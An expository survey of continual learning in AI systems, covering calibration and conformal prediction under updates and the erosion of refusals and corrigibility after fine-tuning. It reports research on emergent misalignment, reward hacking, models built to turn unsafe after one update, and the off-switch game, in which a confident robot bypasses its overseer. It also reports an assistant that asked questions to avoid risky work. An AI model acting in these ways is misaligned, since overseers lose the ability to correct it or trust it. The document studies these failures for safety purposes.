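Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model's stated confidence less accurate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measures this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In one setting, supervised fine-tuning worsened the score on TruthfulQA by 14.7 points, and the paper's method worsened it by 9.1. The Brier score also gets worse when a model makes more mistakes, so part of each increase may come from wrong answers rather than poorly matched confidence.

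### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The share of cases in which the set does contain it is called coverage. In the split version, the operator sets some labelled cases aside and never trains on them:

1. Run the model on 200 held-out cases.
2. Give each case the score $s=-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model gave the truth little probability.
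3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate. For 90% coverage, $201\times0.9=180.9$, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 1.90, the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least about 15%. If the hospital model gives a patient a 70% probability of bacterial pneumonia, 20% of COVID-19 and 10% of healthy lungs, the set contains bacterial pneumonia and COVID-19.

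The guarantee assumes that the new case is drawn in the same way as the held-out ones. Its score is then equally likely to land in any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands in the lowest 181 is 181/201, or just over 90%. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces larger sets. The 90% is an average across patients, so it isn't guaranteed for every kind of patient.

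The argument holds only if the same model scores the old cases and the new one. Suppose an update makes the model more confident, and the same patient now gets 93% for pneumonia, 5% for COVID-19 and 2% for healthy lungs. If the patient has COVID-19, the model's top answer is wrong both before and after the update, so accuracy doesn't change. But the stored threshold still admits only answers above 15%, so the set no longer includes COVID-19.

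### Coverage can fall while accuracy holds

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured how often this happens. They used LoRA to fine-tune five fairly small models on eight sequences of tasks each. The models were Pythia with 0.4 and 1.4 billion weights, Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. Two sequences rotated through standard collections of language tasks; three moved from general questions to law, medicine or code; one used exam questions of rising difficulty; one used news on changing topics; and the last mixed several of these. After each task, they tested the model on all the tasks so far, using the thresholds from before the update.

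Shihab and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage. In the seven sequences with fixed answer choices, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points by the end, while accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points. They report that coverage loss averaged 3.4 times accuracy loss, though the averages in their table give a ratio nearer 3.7. In the most extreme case they describe, coverage for the larger Llama model fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, with accuracy within three points of where it began.

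One of the paper's examples of coverage falling while accuracy holds steady is weaker than it looks. After the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, its coverage on a test of logical inference fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy changed by only two points. But the test has three possible answers and the model started at 30% accuracy, no better than guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

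The larger Llama model lost more coverage than the smaller one (24.6 points against 17.6) but less accuracy. Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models give sharper probabilities, so a small change in the weights moves more true answers across the threshold. This is plausible, but the larger of the two Pythia models lost less coverage than the smaller one.

They also tested ten standard methods for reducing forgetting on the larger Llama model and the mixed sequence. Plain fine-tuning lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 of coverage. Elastic weight consolidation lost 4.1 and 28.5. Replay with a 5% store did best, losing 1.7 points of accuracy, but it still lost 22.8 of coverage. *SAMix* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that also found that reducing forgetting doesn't by itself keep a network calibrated.

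### Recalibrating on held-out cases

Since the old threshold is the problem, the obvious repair is to compute a new one. Shihab and colleagues call their version calibration replay:

1. For each task, store 200 labelled cases and keep them out of all training.
2. After every update, run the new model on the stored cases of every task.
3. Compute a separate threshold for each task from the new scores.

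This requires no further training and only 1,600 stored cases for eight tasks. The table compares it with other repairs for the larger Llama model on the mixed sequence.

| Repair | Coverage lost |
|---|---|
| None (old thresholds) | 33.1 points |
| One threshold from the latest task | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| Calibration replay | 1.8 |
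| 1,000 fresh cases for each task | 1.1 |

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. With two possible answers and $T=2$, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. A threshold pooled across tasks fails because it can reach 90% coverage on average by covering 98% of an easy task and 82% of an equally common hard one.

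Calibration replay reduced the average coverage loss from 20.6 points to about 1.5 across all the models and the seven sequences with fixed choices. Storing fewer cases worked less well. With 50 cases per task, the loss in the mixed sequence was 4.8 points.

The method corrects the threshold without changing the model's weights. Even so, one table reports a much smaller accuracy loss for it than for plain fine-tuning, while another shows accuracy unchanged. If the updated model is less able to tell answers apart, the method can restore coverage just by making the prediction sets larger. A set that lists every possible answer has perfect coverage but is useless. Shihab and colleagues don't report the size of their sets, so it's hard to tell how useful the repaired predictions would be.

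The guarantee also covers only tasks with a fixed list of answers. Their test on writing code, which they call exploratory, uses a rougher measure. The stored cases have to resemble current ones too. If the hospital's 200 X-rays all date from 2019, recalibrating on them makes the model's sets reliable for patients from that year, but they may not be reliable for current patients.

Finally, the software needs to identify which task a new case belongs to, or it can't choose the threshold. Serra and Buettner address this problem for temperature scaling. They found that image classifiers were much more confident on the latest task than on earlier ones, so a single temperature suited neither. Their method estimates how far the inputs are from the latest task and sets the temperature accordingly.

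### Self-distillation and borrowed confidence

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) uses a copy of the model that can see a demonstration to guide the model's own answers. This preserves old skills fairly well, but Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the model also learns to sound as confident as the copy. The copy has good reason to be confident because it has seen the solution in the demonstration, which the model won't have when a user asks.

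Their remedy changes only the confidence that the model learns to state:

1. The model tries each training question eight times without help.
2. Software checks the answers. If three are right, the target confidence is 3/8, or 0.375.
3. The software writes this number over the stated confidence in both the model's answer and the copy's demonstration.
4. Training then continues as in SDFT.

Qwen3 with 8 billion weights was trained on two tasks in turn and tested on the second. The last column shows the chance that the model states strictly higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one.

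| Second task | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Original model | 30.9% | 0.587 | 31% |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 46.2% | 0.513 | 23% |
| Chemistry | SDFT with the remedy | 48.6% | 0.126 | 66% |
| Tool use | Original model | 64.7% | 0.324 | 40% |
| Tool use | SDFT | 64.7% | 0.352 | 0% |
| Tool use | SDFT with the remedy | 66.2% | 0.253 | 51% |

Zhang and colleagues overstate the damage when they say that sequential updates broke calibration on chemistry. The calibration error after the updates was 0.513, but the original model's was even higher. The damage is clearer on tool use. Accuracy there was the same as before any training, but the model now stated an average confidence of 99.9%, and its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

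Both tests use the task the model learned last, so they don't show what happens to confidence on older tasks. The remedy also barely helped Olmo 3, a 7-billion-weight model, on tool use. Its ECE only fell from 0.294 to 0.285, because the model went from overconfidence to underconfidence, stating 43% confidence while being right 68% of the time. When software can't check the model's answers, Zhang and colleagues compare them with the informed copy's answer, which worked nearly as well for Qwen3.

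### A test on X-ray diffraction

Materials scientists identify how a metal's atoms are arranged from the rings that X-rays form after passing through it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for 2D XRD Interpretation Using Simulated and Experimental Data*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise three crystal structures. The data arrived in four blocks, with new metals appearing in later blocks. The network's final layer is designed to lower its confidence on inputs far from its training data. The table shows results on real measurements after the last block.

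| Strategy | Accuracy | ECE | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data | 99.4% | 0.9% | 8.5 hours |
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.2% | 12.0% | 2.3 hours |
| Distillation alone | 89.3% | 19.4% | 1.6 hours |
| Replay alone | 97.5% | 6.8% | 4.7 hours |
| Replay with distillation | 98.3% | 6.6% | 4.4 hours |

Replay with distillation, the strategy Wang and colleagues propose, came within about a point of full retraining in accuracy and took half the time, but its calibration error was about seven times as large. Replay therefore preserved calibration to some extent, but less well than accuracy. The difference between the two replay strategies is too small to mean much, given how much results varied between runs.

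In a separate test without sequential updates, the same kind of network was tested on metals absent from its training data, though their structures were among the three it had learned. It classified 50.3% of the real measurements correctly, with an ECE of 41.5%. Yet it rejected every image of silicon carbide, whose structure was not among the three, and every image of pure noise. So a detector of unfamiliar inputs can catch every clearly foreign image while the network remains badly overconfident about new images that resemble its training data.

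### When the world changes between updates

Recalibrating after each update doesn't help if the cases change next week. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold as true answers come in:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

The target error rate is $\alpha$, and $\alpha_t$ is the rate the software uses to compute the threshold for case $t$. $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set excludes the true answer and 0 if it includes it, and $\gamma$ controls the size of the steps. Suppose $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.10$ and $\gamma=0.05$, and the software computes each threshold from the same 200 scores.

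1. The first set misses. Then $\alpha_2=0.10+0.05(0.10-1)=0.055$, and the threshold moves from the 181st smallest score to the 190th, so the next set is larger.
2. The second set contains the true answer. Then $\alpha_3=0.055+0.05(0.10-0)=0.060$, and the threshold moves to the 189th.
3. The third set also contains it. Then $\alpha_4=0.065$, and the threshold moves to the 188th.

Each miss lowers the rate by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so the changes balance when nine in ten cases are successes, which is 90% coverage. Gibbs and Candès proved that coverage approaches this level in the long run for any sequence of cases, whatever has shifted. With these settings, the share of misses over 1,000 cases can't differ from 10% by more than 1.9 percentage points.

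However, a system could meet a long-run average target and still behave badly, for example by listing every possible answer nine times and no answer the tenth. Coverage may also be poor in the weeks just after a sudden change, even if the long-run average is on target. A larger $\gamma$ makes the system react faster but also makes the set sizes vary more.

The method needs true answers, although they can come late. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies a version of it to forecasts from 2022 to 2024, with a step size of 0.01, and proves a similar bound for delayed outcomes. A delay of 10 steps adds only one percentage point to that bound over 1,000 forecasts. If the hospital's diagnoses take months to confirm, the long-run guarantee would still hold, but the threshold would always be based on patients seen months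 earlier.

*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) observes that most research of this kind adjusts the threshold and takes the model as given. In a continual learner, both the threshold and the model change. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) pairs recalibration after detected drift with a simple linear model that keeps learning. When a fixed pre-trained model was used instead, intervals tended to be wider and coverage less steady after a change. For a language model, it seems sensible to refit the threshold on held-out cases at every update and use the adaptive rule between updates.

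### New facts and "I don't know"

Teaching a model new facts can also make it hallucinate, or state something false as if it were true. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and, as they learned them, gave more wrong answers about things they had previously got right. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that the newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

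*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes much of the hallucination after fine-tuning to forgetting among similar names. After a model learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It didn't make these mistakes when the invented places were named with codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", even when it learned many new facts. The effect resembles a ROME edit that changes the location of Marlow Paints along with that of Halden Tools.

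The paper reduces these hallucinations with self-distillation, or by freezing some of the weights when the model has no new facts to learn. But Zhang and colleagues found that self-distillation can also inflate stated confidence, so an operator who uses it to protect facts should check confidence separately.

The way developers score models adds to the problem. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common tests reward guessing, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points instead, guessing pays only when

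$$p-c(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Penalizing wrong answers affects which update an operator releases. Suppose the current version answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 72 right and declines the rest. A new version answers all 100 and gets 76 right. The new version gets more questions right, but if each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 3, it scores $76-72=4$ and the current one scores $72-24=48$.

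### When to ask a person

The right threshold for asking depends on costs. If a mistake costs $C$ and a person's check costs $a$, asking is worthwhile when $(1-p)C>a$, which means when confidence $p$ is below $1-a/C$. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a check, the system should ask whenever it is less than 90% likely to be right. (This assumes that the person gets the answer right.)

Asking also has to cost something in training, or the model may ask questions to avoid risky work, as Cursor's Composer did.

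A system that uses prediction sets can refer a case to a person whenever the set contains more than one answer, or none. But with 90% coverage, fewer than 90% of the single answers may be right. Out of 1,000 cases, 600 might get a single answer, with 80 of those wrong, while 20 of the other 400 sets leave out the right answer. Coverage is then 90%, but only about 87% of the answers nobody checks are right.

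The number has to be set again after each update:

1. Run the new version on recent held-out cases for each task.
2. Find the stated confidence at which about 90% of answers are right, or whatever share the costs require. With only 40 answers near that level, the measured share could be off by nearly ten points either way, so a cautious operator leaves a margin.
3. Estimate how many cases a day will now go to people, and whether they can handle them.
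4. After release, have people check a random sample of the answers the system didn't refer to them.

Sometimes no confidence threshold can identify answers reliable enough to go unchecked. In the example with 200 questions, the old version's 100 most confident answers were right 95% of the time, so a person had to check only the other 100. In the new version, even the answers given with 95% confidence are right only 87.5% of the time. If unchecked answers must be right 90% of the time, a person should check all 200 until the developer repairs the model or restores the old one. Wang and colleagues include human review and a repeated scan among the possible responses to an uncertain diffraction reading, but they haven't tested either in a working laboratory.

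The random sample matters because people otherwise see only cases the system was unsure about. Their labels would then never include a confident mistake, and the held-out cases would gradually fill up with difficult ones. If the new version's stated 95% confidence were accurate, people checking 100 such answers would find about 5 mistakes, but here they would find 12 or 13.

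## Keeping safety behaviour and acceptance of correction

A system that hands doubtful cases to a person and refuses dangerous requests has to keep doing both after each update. Both behaviours come from training, so later training can weaken them. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

Their models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two models on correct medical advice. The share of harmful requests refused then fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and by 31 points for Qwen3.5 (9 billion) when it answered without reasoning first. These were side observations from only 35 requests, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. A likely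 cause is that medical questions give a model no practice in refusing.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other areas too, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave answers to unrelated questions that conflicted with what its developers and users wanted. For instance, it claimed that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational, so the model had apparently learned something about the intent behind the code.

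Misaligned answers are often rare after a model is trained on flawed data. Kaplan cites tests of nine open models in which 0.68% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% without it. The effect also depends on the topic of the training data. Qwen 2.5 models were fairly resistant to insecure code, but training on bad medical advice made one of them misaligned.

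A deployed system can meet such data by accident, for instance if a coding assistant trains on insecure suggestions that programmers accepted.

### How much different training methods change

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on maths problems and on programming. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL) with software checking the answers, and SFT with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. They then measured 15 properties, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery, power-seeking and corrigibility.

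SFT changed scores by an average of 4.96 points, up or down, and RL by 1.53. Using a margin of 5 points, Elcock and colleagues count 18 of the 60 scores (15 for each of four models) as changed after SFT and 3 after RL. SFT had its largest effects on safety and on controllability, the group of properties that includes corrigibility.

After SFT, 28 scores had risen and 30 had fallen, and about half the changes were improvements. An average in which gains and losses cancelled would show almost no change, even though one score had moved by 26 points.

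On two of the models, the strongest KL penalty reduced the average change across a more detailed set of scores from 4.68 points to 2.29. The penalty pulls a model towards its starting point whether a change was good or bad, so it also removed some improvements. Stopping SFT early is unlikely to prevent the damage, because much of it can happen by the time the model has learned the task.

These results fit earlier evidence that RL tends to cause less forgetting than SFT. Gentler SFT settings might narrow the gap, as they did for other abilities in the study by Joshi and colleagues. The corrigibility score comes from questions about what a model would prefer, which is weaker evidence than watching what an agent does when someone tries to stop it.

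### Measuring a change in disposition

Small changes in safety are hard to distinguish from chance variation. Kaplan calculates that reliably detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% before an update to 0.9% afterwards takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. Betley and colleagues' evaluation had eight questions, and repeating them doesn't make the answers independent.

Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, designed a test of a model's disposition, by which he means its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. It works like this:

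1. For each disposition there are 30 questions, each in six wordings. One set tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Another tests whether it turns down resources and access that its task doesn't require.
2. Each model answers every question twice. Since both sets of answers come from the same model, any difference between them is due to chance.
3. A language model from another family labels each answer as aligned or not.
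4. To create damage of a known size, Kaplan fine-tunes a model on 6,000 medical questions and makes a chosen share of the answers subtly harmful. He compares the result with a model trained on correct answers only.

The table shows how many points less often Qwen3.5 gave aligned answers than the version trained on correct advice.

| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
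| Turning down extra resources, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Turning down extra resources, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Accepting oversight, reasoning off | 1.7 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 17.2 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice looked no different from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on. With reasoning off, the same model dropped 30 points on extra resources and 10 on accepting oversight. An operator who tests a model with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money could release a model that behaves in ways the tests didn't show.

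The reasoning doesn't seem to conceal bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop at 75% harmful advice from about 21 points to 5. Using 256 tokens of repeated dots may also have helped a little, though this result is less certain. Reasoning may help because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason.

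Kaplan also found that signals inside the models shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, even when the models' answers didn't. But training Qwen on correct advice had already shifted its power-seeking signal without making its behaviour less aligned, and that shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful advice. A change in such a signal is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the change from a harmless update.

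For these two dispositions, the test can detect changes of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. In a trial run with seven dispositions, the overall score did not reflect the change because the change was concentrated in a few of them. The main weaknesses are that Kaplan tested only two small models and decided himself which answers count as aligned. The questions also look like test questions, though those that looked most like tests showed no more or less change than the others.

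### Repairing refusals after fine-tuning

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its model, possibly on harmful data. Their method prepares one repair for each base model in advance:

1. The company trains a copy of the model briefly on harmful answers and ordinary tasks, as a customer might.
2. It freezes the copy, adds a LoRA module, and trains the module to restore refusals without harming the ordinary tasks.
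3. It repeats both steps many times, so the module has to work on a copy that gets steadily worse.
4. It adds the finished module to any customer's version of the model.

After training on 1,000 harmful examples, the 8-billion-weight Llama model answered only 11% of new harmful requests safely. TRACE raised this to 100%, while the best of six other methods raised it to 23%. When customers mixed harmful examples with a useful task, SafeDelta, an older method, did about as well as TRACE. With TRACE, accuracy on the customers' tasks changed by at most 1.7 points.

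This result is impressive, but it covers only refusals after a single round of fine-tuning. A system that has learned for a year might be too different from the base model for the same module to work. Refusals can also recover while other problems remain. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become misaligned in other ways. Safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it was still misaligned when it acted as an agent.

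### Passing every test and failing after one update

A model that passes every possible black-box test, which examines only inputs and outputs, may still become unsafe at its next update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. Two networks can give the same output for every input but change differently in the same training step, because the step depends on their weights.

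A tiny network can show how. It takes two numbers as input, $a$ for an ordinary request and $b$ for a harmful one. It has two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Its output is $v_1h_1+v_2h_2$, with $v_1=1$ and $v_2=0$, and measures how far the network complies.

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit, $h_1$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| Second hidden unit, $h_2$ | $b$ | $a+10b$ |
| Output before the update | $a$ | $a$ |
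| Output for a harmful request after the update | 0 | 1 |

Before the update, both networks comply with an ordinary request ($a=1$, $b=0$) and output zero for a harmful one ($a=0$, $b=1$). Testing their outputs cannot distinguish the two networks, because the second unit has no effect on the output.

The update is one training step on an ordinary request with a target output of 2. The current output of 1 is too low by 1, so with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises each $v$ by 0.1 times the value of its hidden unit. In the robust network, the second unit is 0 for this request and $v_2$ stays at 0. In the fragile network, the second unit is 1 and $v_2$ rises to 0.1. A harmful request sets that unit to 10, so the output becomes $0.1\times10=1$. (The step also changes the weights leading into the first unit, but that doesn't affect the harmful request.)

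Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, someone can rearrange a network's last two layers in this way for any forbidden answer and any update data. The rearrangement changes no output, so black-box testing before an update can't guarantee safety after it, even with unlimited questions. The number of forbidden answers a network can hide grows in proportion to its number of hidden units.

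They also built fragile language models, one for each kind of failure. They trained each model to give good answers with its current weights, but bad answers after a simulated training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights.

| Data for the single update | Safe answers, ordinary model | Safe answers, fragile model | Trivia accuracy, fragile model | Private facts revealed, fragile model |
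|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| The same 32 examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Dolly, a similar collection | 98.7% | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
| GSM8K, maths problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

The trivia scores fell because the model had learned to give false answers on purpose. In a shorter summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues add that the failure persists across hundreds of update steps.

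This shows that such models are possible, but not that they are common. The ordinary model hardly changed, and the fragile ones had to be trained deliberately. The fragile models also barely reacted to maths problems, and Bakman and colleagues couldn't make the method work with a step size ten times smaller. They don't claim that ordinary training produces this behaviour, though they think milder forms could arise naturally.

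For now, the result matters most to operators who download a model from a source they don't trust. They can make the planned update on a copy and test the updated copy. The proof doesn't rule out finding the problem this way, because it covers only tests made before an update.

### Do successive updates drift towards misalignment?

Ordinary updates might also make a system misaligned gradually, without anyone intending it. The argument for this has four premises:

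- The system keeps changing, and nothing limits how far it can move from the version people tested.
- Its updates reward success at its work, and nobody has selected the data with safety in mind.
- Some updates make it less safe, and later ones don't reliably undo the damage.
- Tests miss some of the damage or find it too late.

If all of this stays true for long enough, the system will probably become misaligned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons to worry about unlimited change and unselected data. According to the post, these risks make companies somewhat unlikely to offer the public a system whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable, but open-source versions will likely appear once continual learning is widespread.

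The weakest premise may be that later updates don't undo the damage. Suppose each update moves a safety score by one point, up or down at random. After 400 updates, the score will typically be about 20 points from where it started. If each update also includes enough safety training to undo 5% of the accumulated change, the typical distance levels off at about 3 points.

Elcock and colleagues found that gains and losses nearly balanced, which looks more like random movement than a steady decline. But harmless fine-tuning has repeatedly weakened refusals, so the effect on refusals does seem to be systematic.

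Some bad changes might also be unusually hard to remove. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that ambitious long-term goals tend to last. A system with such a goal has a reason to pass it on, since more systems would then work towards it. If each update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a lasting goal of this kind, the chance of having one after 1,000 updates would be 63%. If tests caught and removed nine out of ten such goals, it would be about 10%. Nobody knows the real rates, but the risk depends as much on how well the tests work as on how often bad goals appear.

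Redwood Research thinks current models are quite unlikely to start working consistently against the people who run them, because they are still poor at stealth, reliability and long-term planning. It expects this protection to weaken as models improve, so good behaviour by earlier models is only limited evidence of how the next one will behave.

The drift argument therefore seems strong for a system that trains without limit on whatever data it receives. It is much weaker if the developer repeatedly resets the system to a tested version, although each reset also discards what it has usefully learned.

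### Three ways a system's values could change

The LessWrong post describes three ways in which continual learning could change what a system aims for.

#### Uncurated training

A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but a deployed system learns from whatever job it has. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI.

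The homework experiment shows only that people will train systems on questionable goals. Emergent misalignment is better evidence, and so are chatbots that learned to put pleasing users ahead of honesty. This route has the most experimental support of the three.

A deployed system can also learn dangerous material that its developer left out of pre-training. A hostile user could present it one example at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole file of harmful training data. As a partial remedy, the post suggests a little training in good character before each new version is released.

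#### Reflection on goals

An assistant trained to be helpful, honest and harmless will face situations in which these aims conflict. It might resolve these conflicts by deciding that one aim always comes first. The post calls this value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for the process in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Utilitarians do this when they replace many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximizing welfare.

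A continual learner can save a conclusion it reached by reflecting and act on it for months. The result could be good, since people have also widened their moral concern by reflecting, but it is hard to predict.

The post's evidence is mainly arguments and comparisons with philosophers. The post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about what would trigger the process, and notes that developers may encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful thought.

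#### Shared memory

If many copies of a system share notes or weight updates, one copy's bad idea can reach the others. Suppose each affected session passes the idea on to 0.9 others on average. Ten affected sessions then lead to about 100 in total before the idea dies out. At an average of 1.1, the idea would keep spreading. A shared file makes a high average more likely because every session may read it.

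Weaker forms of this have already happened. The post cites chatbot personas that persuaded users to start them in new chats and to post prompts that would help others do the same. Redwood Research cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. In both cases the ideas spread through people or public posts, not through a private memory.

One of Kaplan's experiments is mildly reassuring about harmful text in a model's context. He put 100 harmful medical exchanges into Qwen3.5's context, written as if the model had given the advice itself. Its answers about extra resources stayed within 1 point of its answers after correct examples, and it gave no harmful medical advice, though it left more questions unanswered. But he ran this test only with reasoning on, and reasoning had also hidden most of the effect of harmful fine-tuning.

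#### Possible benefits

The post concedes that continual learning could help with safety too. Memories written in ordinary language would give people something to check besides a system's actions and reasoning. A developer could retrain a system soon after it misbehaved in a new situation. A system that remembered what it had done could explain itself better, if it was honest. The post also lists automating safety research as a benefit.

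It expresses less confidence that a method that teaches skills well will teach good behaviour equally well. It generally favours readable text memories over weight updates, but notes that an agent could copy text files to new agents more easily than it could copy its weights.

### The off-switch game

A change in a system's values is less dangerous if people can still stop and correct it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot would have a reason to let them. The robot wants what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and three options:

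- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options. The person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot gains from their knowledge. This changes if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, the robot thinks it is good with probability $p$, and the person decides wrongly 5% of the time. Then

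$$\text{acting}=10p-10(1-p)=20p-10,$$

$$\text{deferring}=0.95\times10p-0.05\times10(1-p)=10p-0.5.$$

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of deferring | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.8 |

In this example, the robot prefers to defer only while its confidence is below the person's accuracy of 95%. As it learns more about what people want, its confidence will often rise past that point. Learning can therefore remove the incentive to defer, even if the robot's goal hasn't changed.

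Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of what the person wants will defer only if it expects the person to decide perfectly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a person with limited rationality and warns against building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

### Objections and remedies

The robot is arguably right to act at 99% confidence, because if its probabilities are accurate, bypassing the person gives better results on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

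But the argument depends on the robot's confidence being accurate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the action's value as a random draw from a probability distribution. A deployed system has only its own estimate of that distribution, and every update can change the estimate. If the robot is 99% confident but right only 90% of the time, it acts even though deferring is worth more (8.5, against 8.0 for acting). Such overconfidence is realistic, since self-distillation can leave a model almost certain of answers that are often wrong.

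In one version of the game, the person also makes more mistakes when less is at stake. Someone who errs 5% of the time when 10 points are at stake would err about 43% of the time when only 1 point is. A robot facing such a person would stop asking about small matters before it stopped asking about large ones, which is often what people want.

A more basic objection is that the game assumes the robot is trying to do what is best for the person. A system that has acquired other goals may have no reason to care what the person's decision reveals. Language models also don't necessarily choose by calculating expected values, so a proof about the game can't replace tests of whether a particular model accepts correction.

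In the game, deferring becomes more attractive if the person makes fewer mistakes or if a bad action does more harm. If the person erred only 1% of the time, the robot would defer until it was 99% sure, instead of 95%. If the person still errs 5% of the time but a bad action loses 1,000 points instead of 10, deferring is better until the robot is more than 99.9% sure.

A developer could also penalise the robot for bypassing the person. In the original example, any penalty above half a point makes deferring better even when the robot is completely certain. But the penalty has to persist through later training, just as refusals do.

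Designers could also give a system starting assumptions that favour deferring to people, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves as an open question. Learning would eventually override those assumptions unless they could withstand a great deal of evidence. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues instead tried to adjust a system's goal so that it would let people switch it off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, at best this produced a robot with no preference between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

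An operator can also reserve some decisions for people. If a payment needs a person's approval in separate software that the assistant can't change, the person gets to decide however confident the assistant is. This covers only the actions for which someone thought to require approval, and the person can still be wrong.

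## Testing, approving and undoing updates

Whether to release an update is itself a decision worth reserving for people. Suppose the assistant that plans errands has learned to buy train tickets, and its developer wants to give the new version to everyone. A sensible procedure goes like this:

1. Freeze a candidate. The developer stops it from learning and saves its weights, memory, instructions and tools together under one version number.
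2. Give the candidate and the current version the same tests.
3. Release the candidate to about 1% of users.
4. Watch complaints, corrections and failed tasks, and have people check a random sample of answers.
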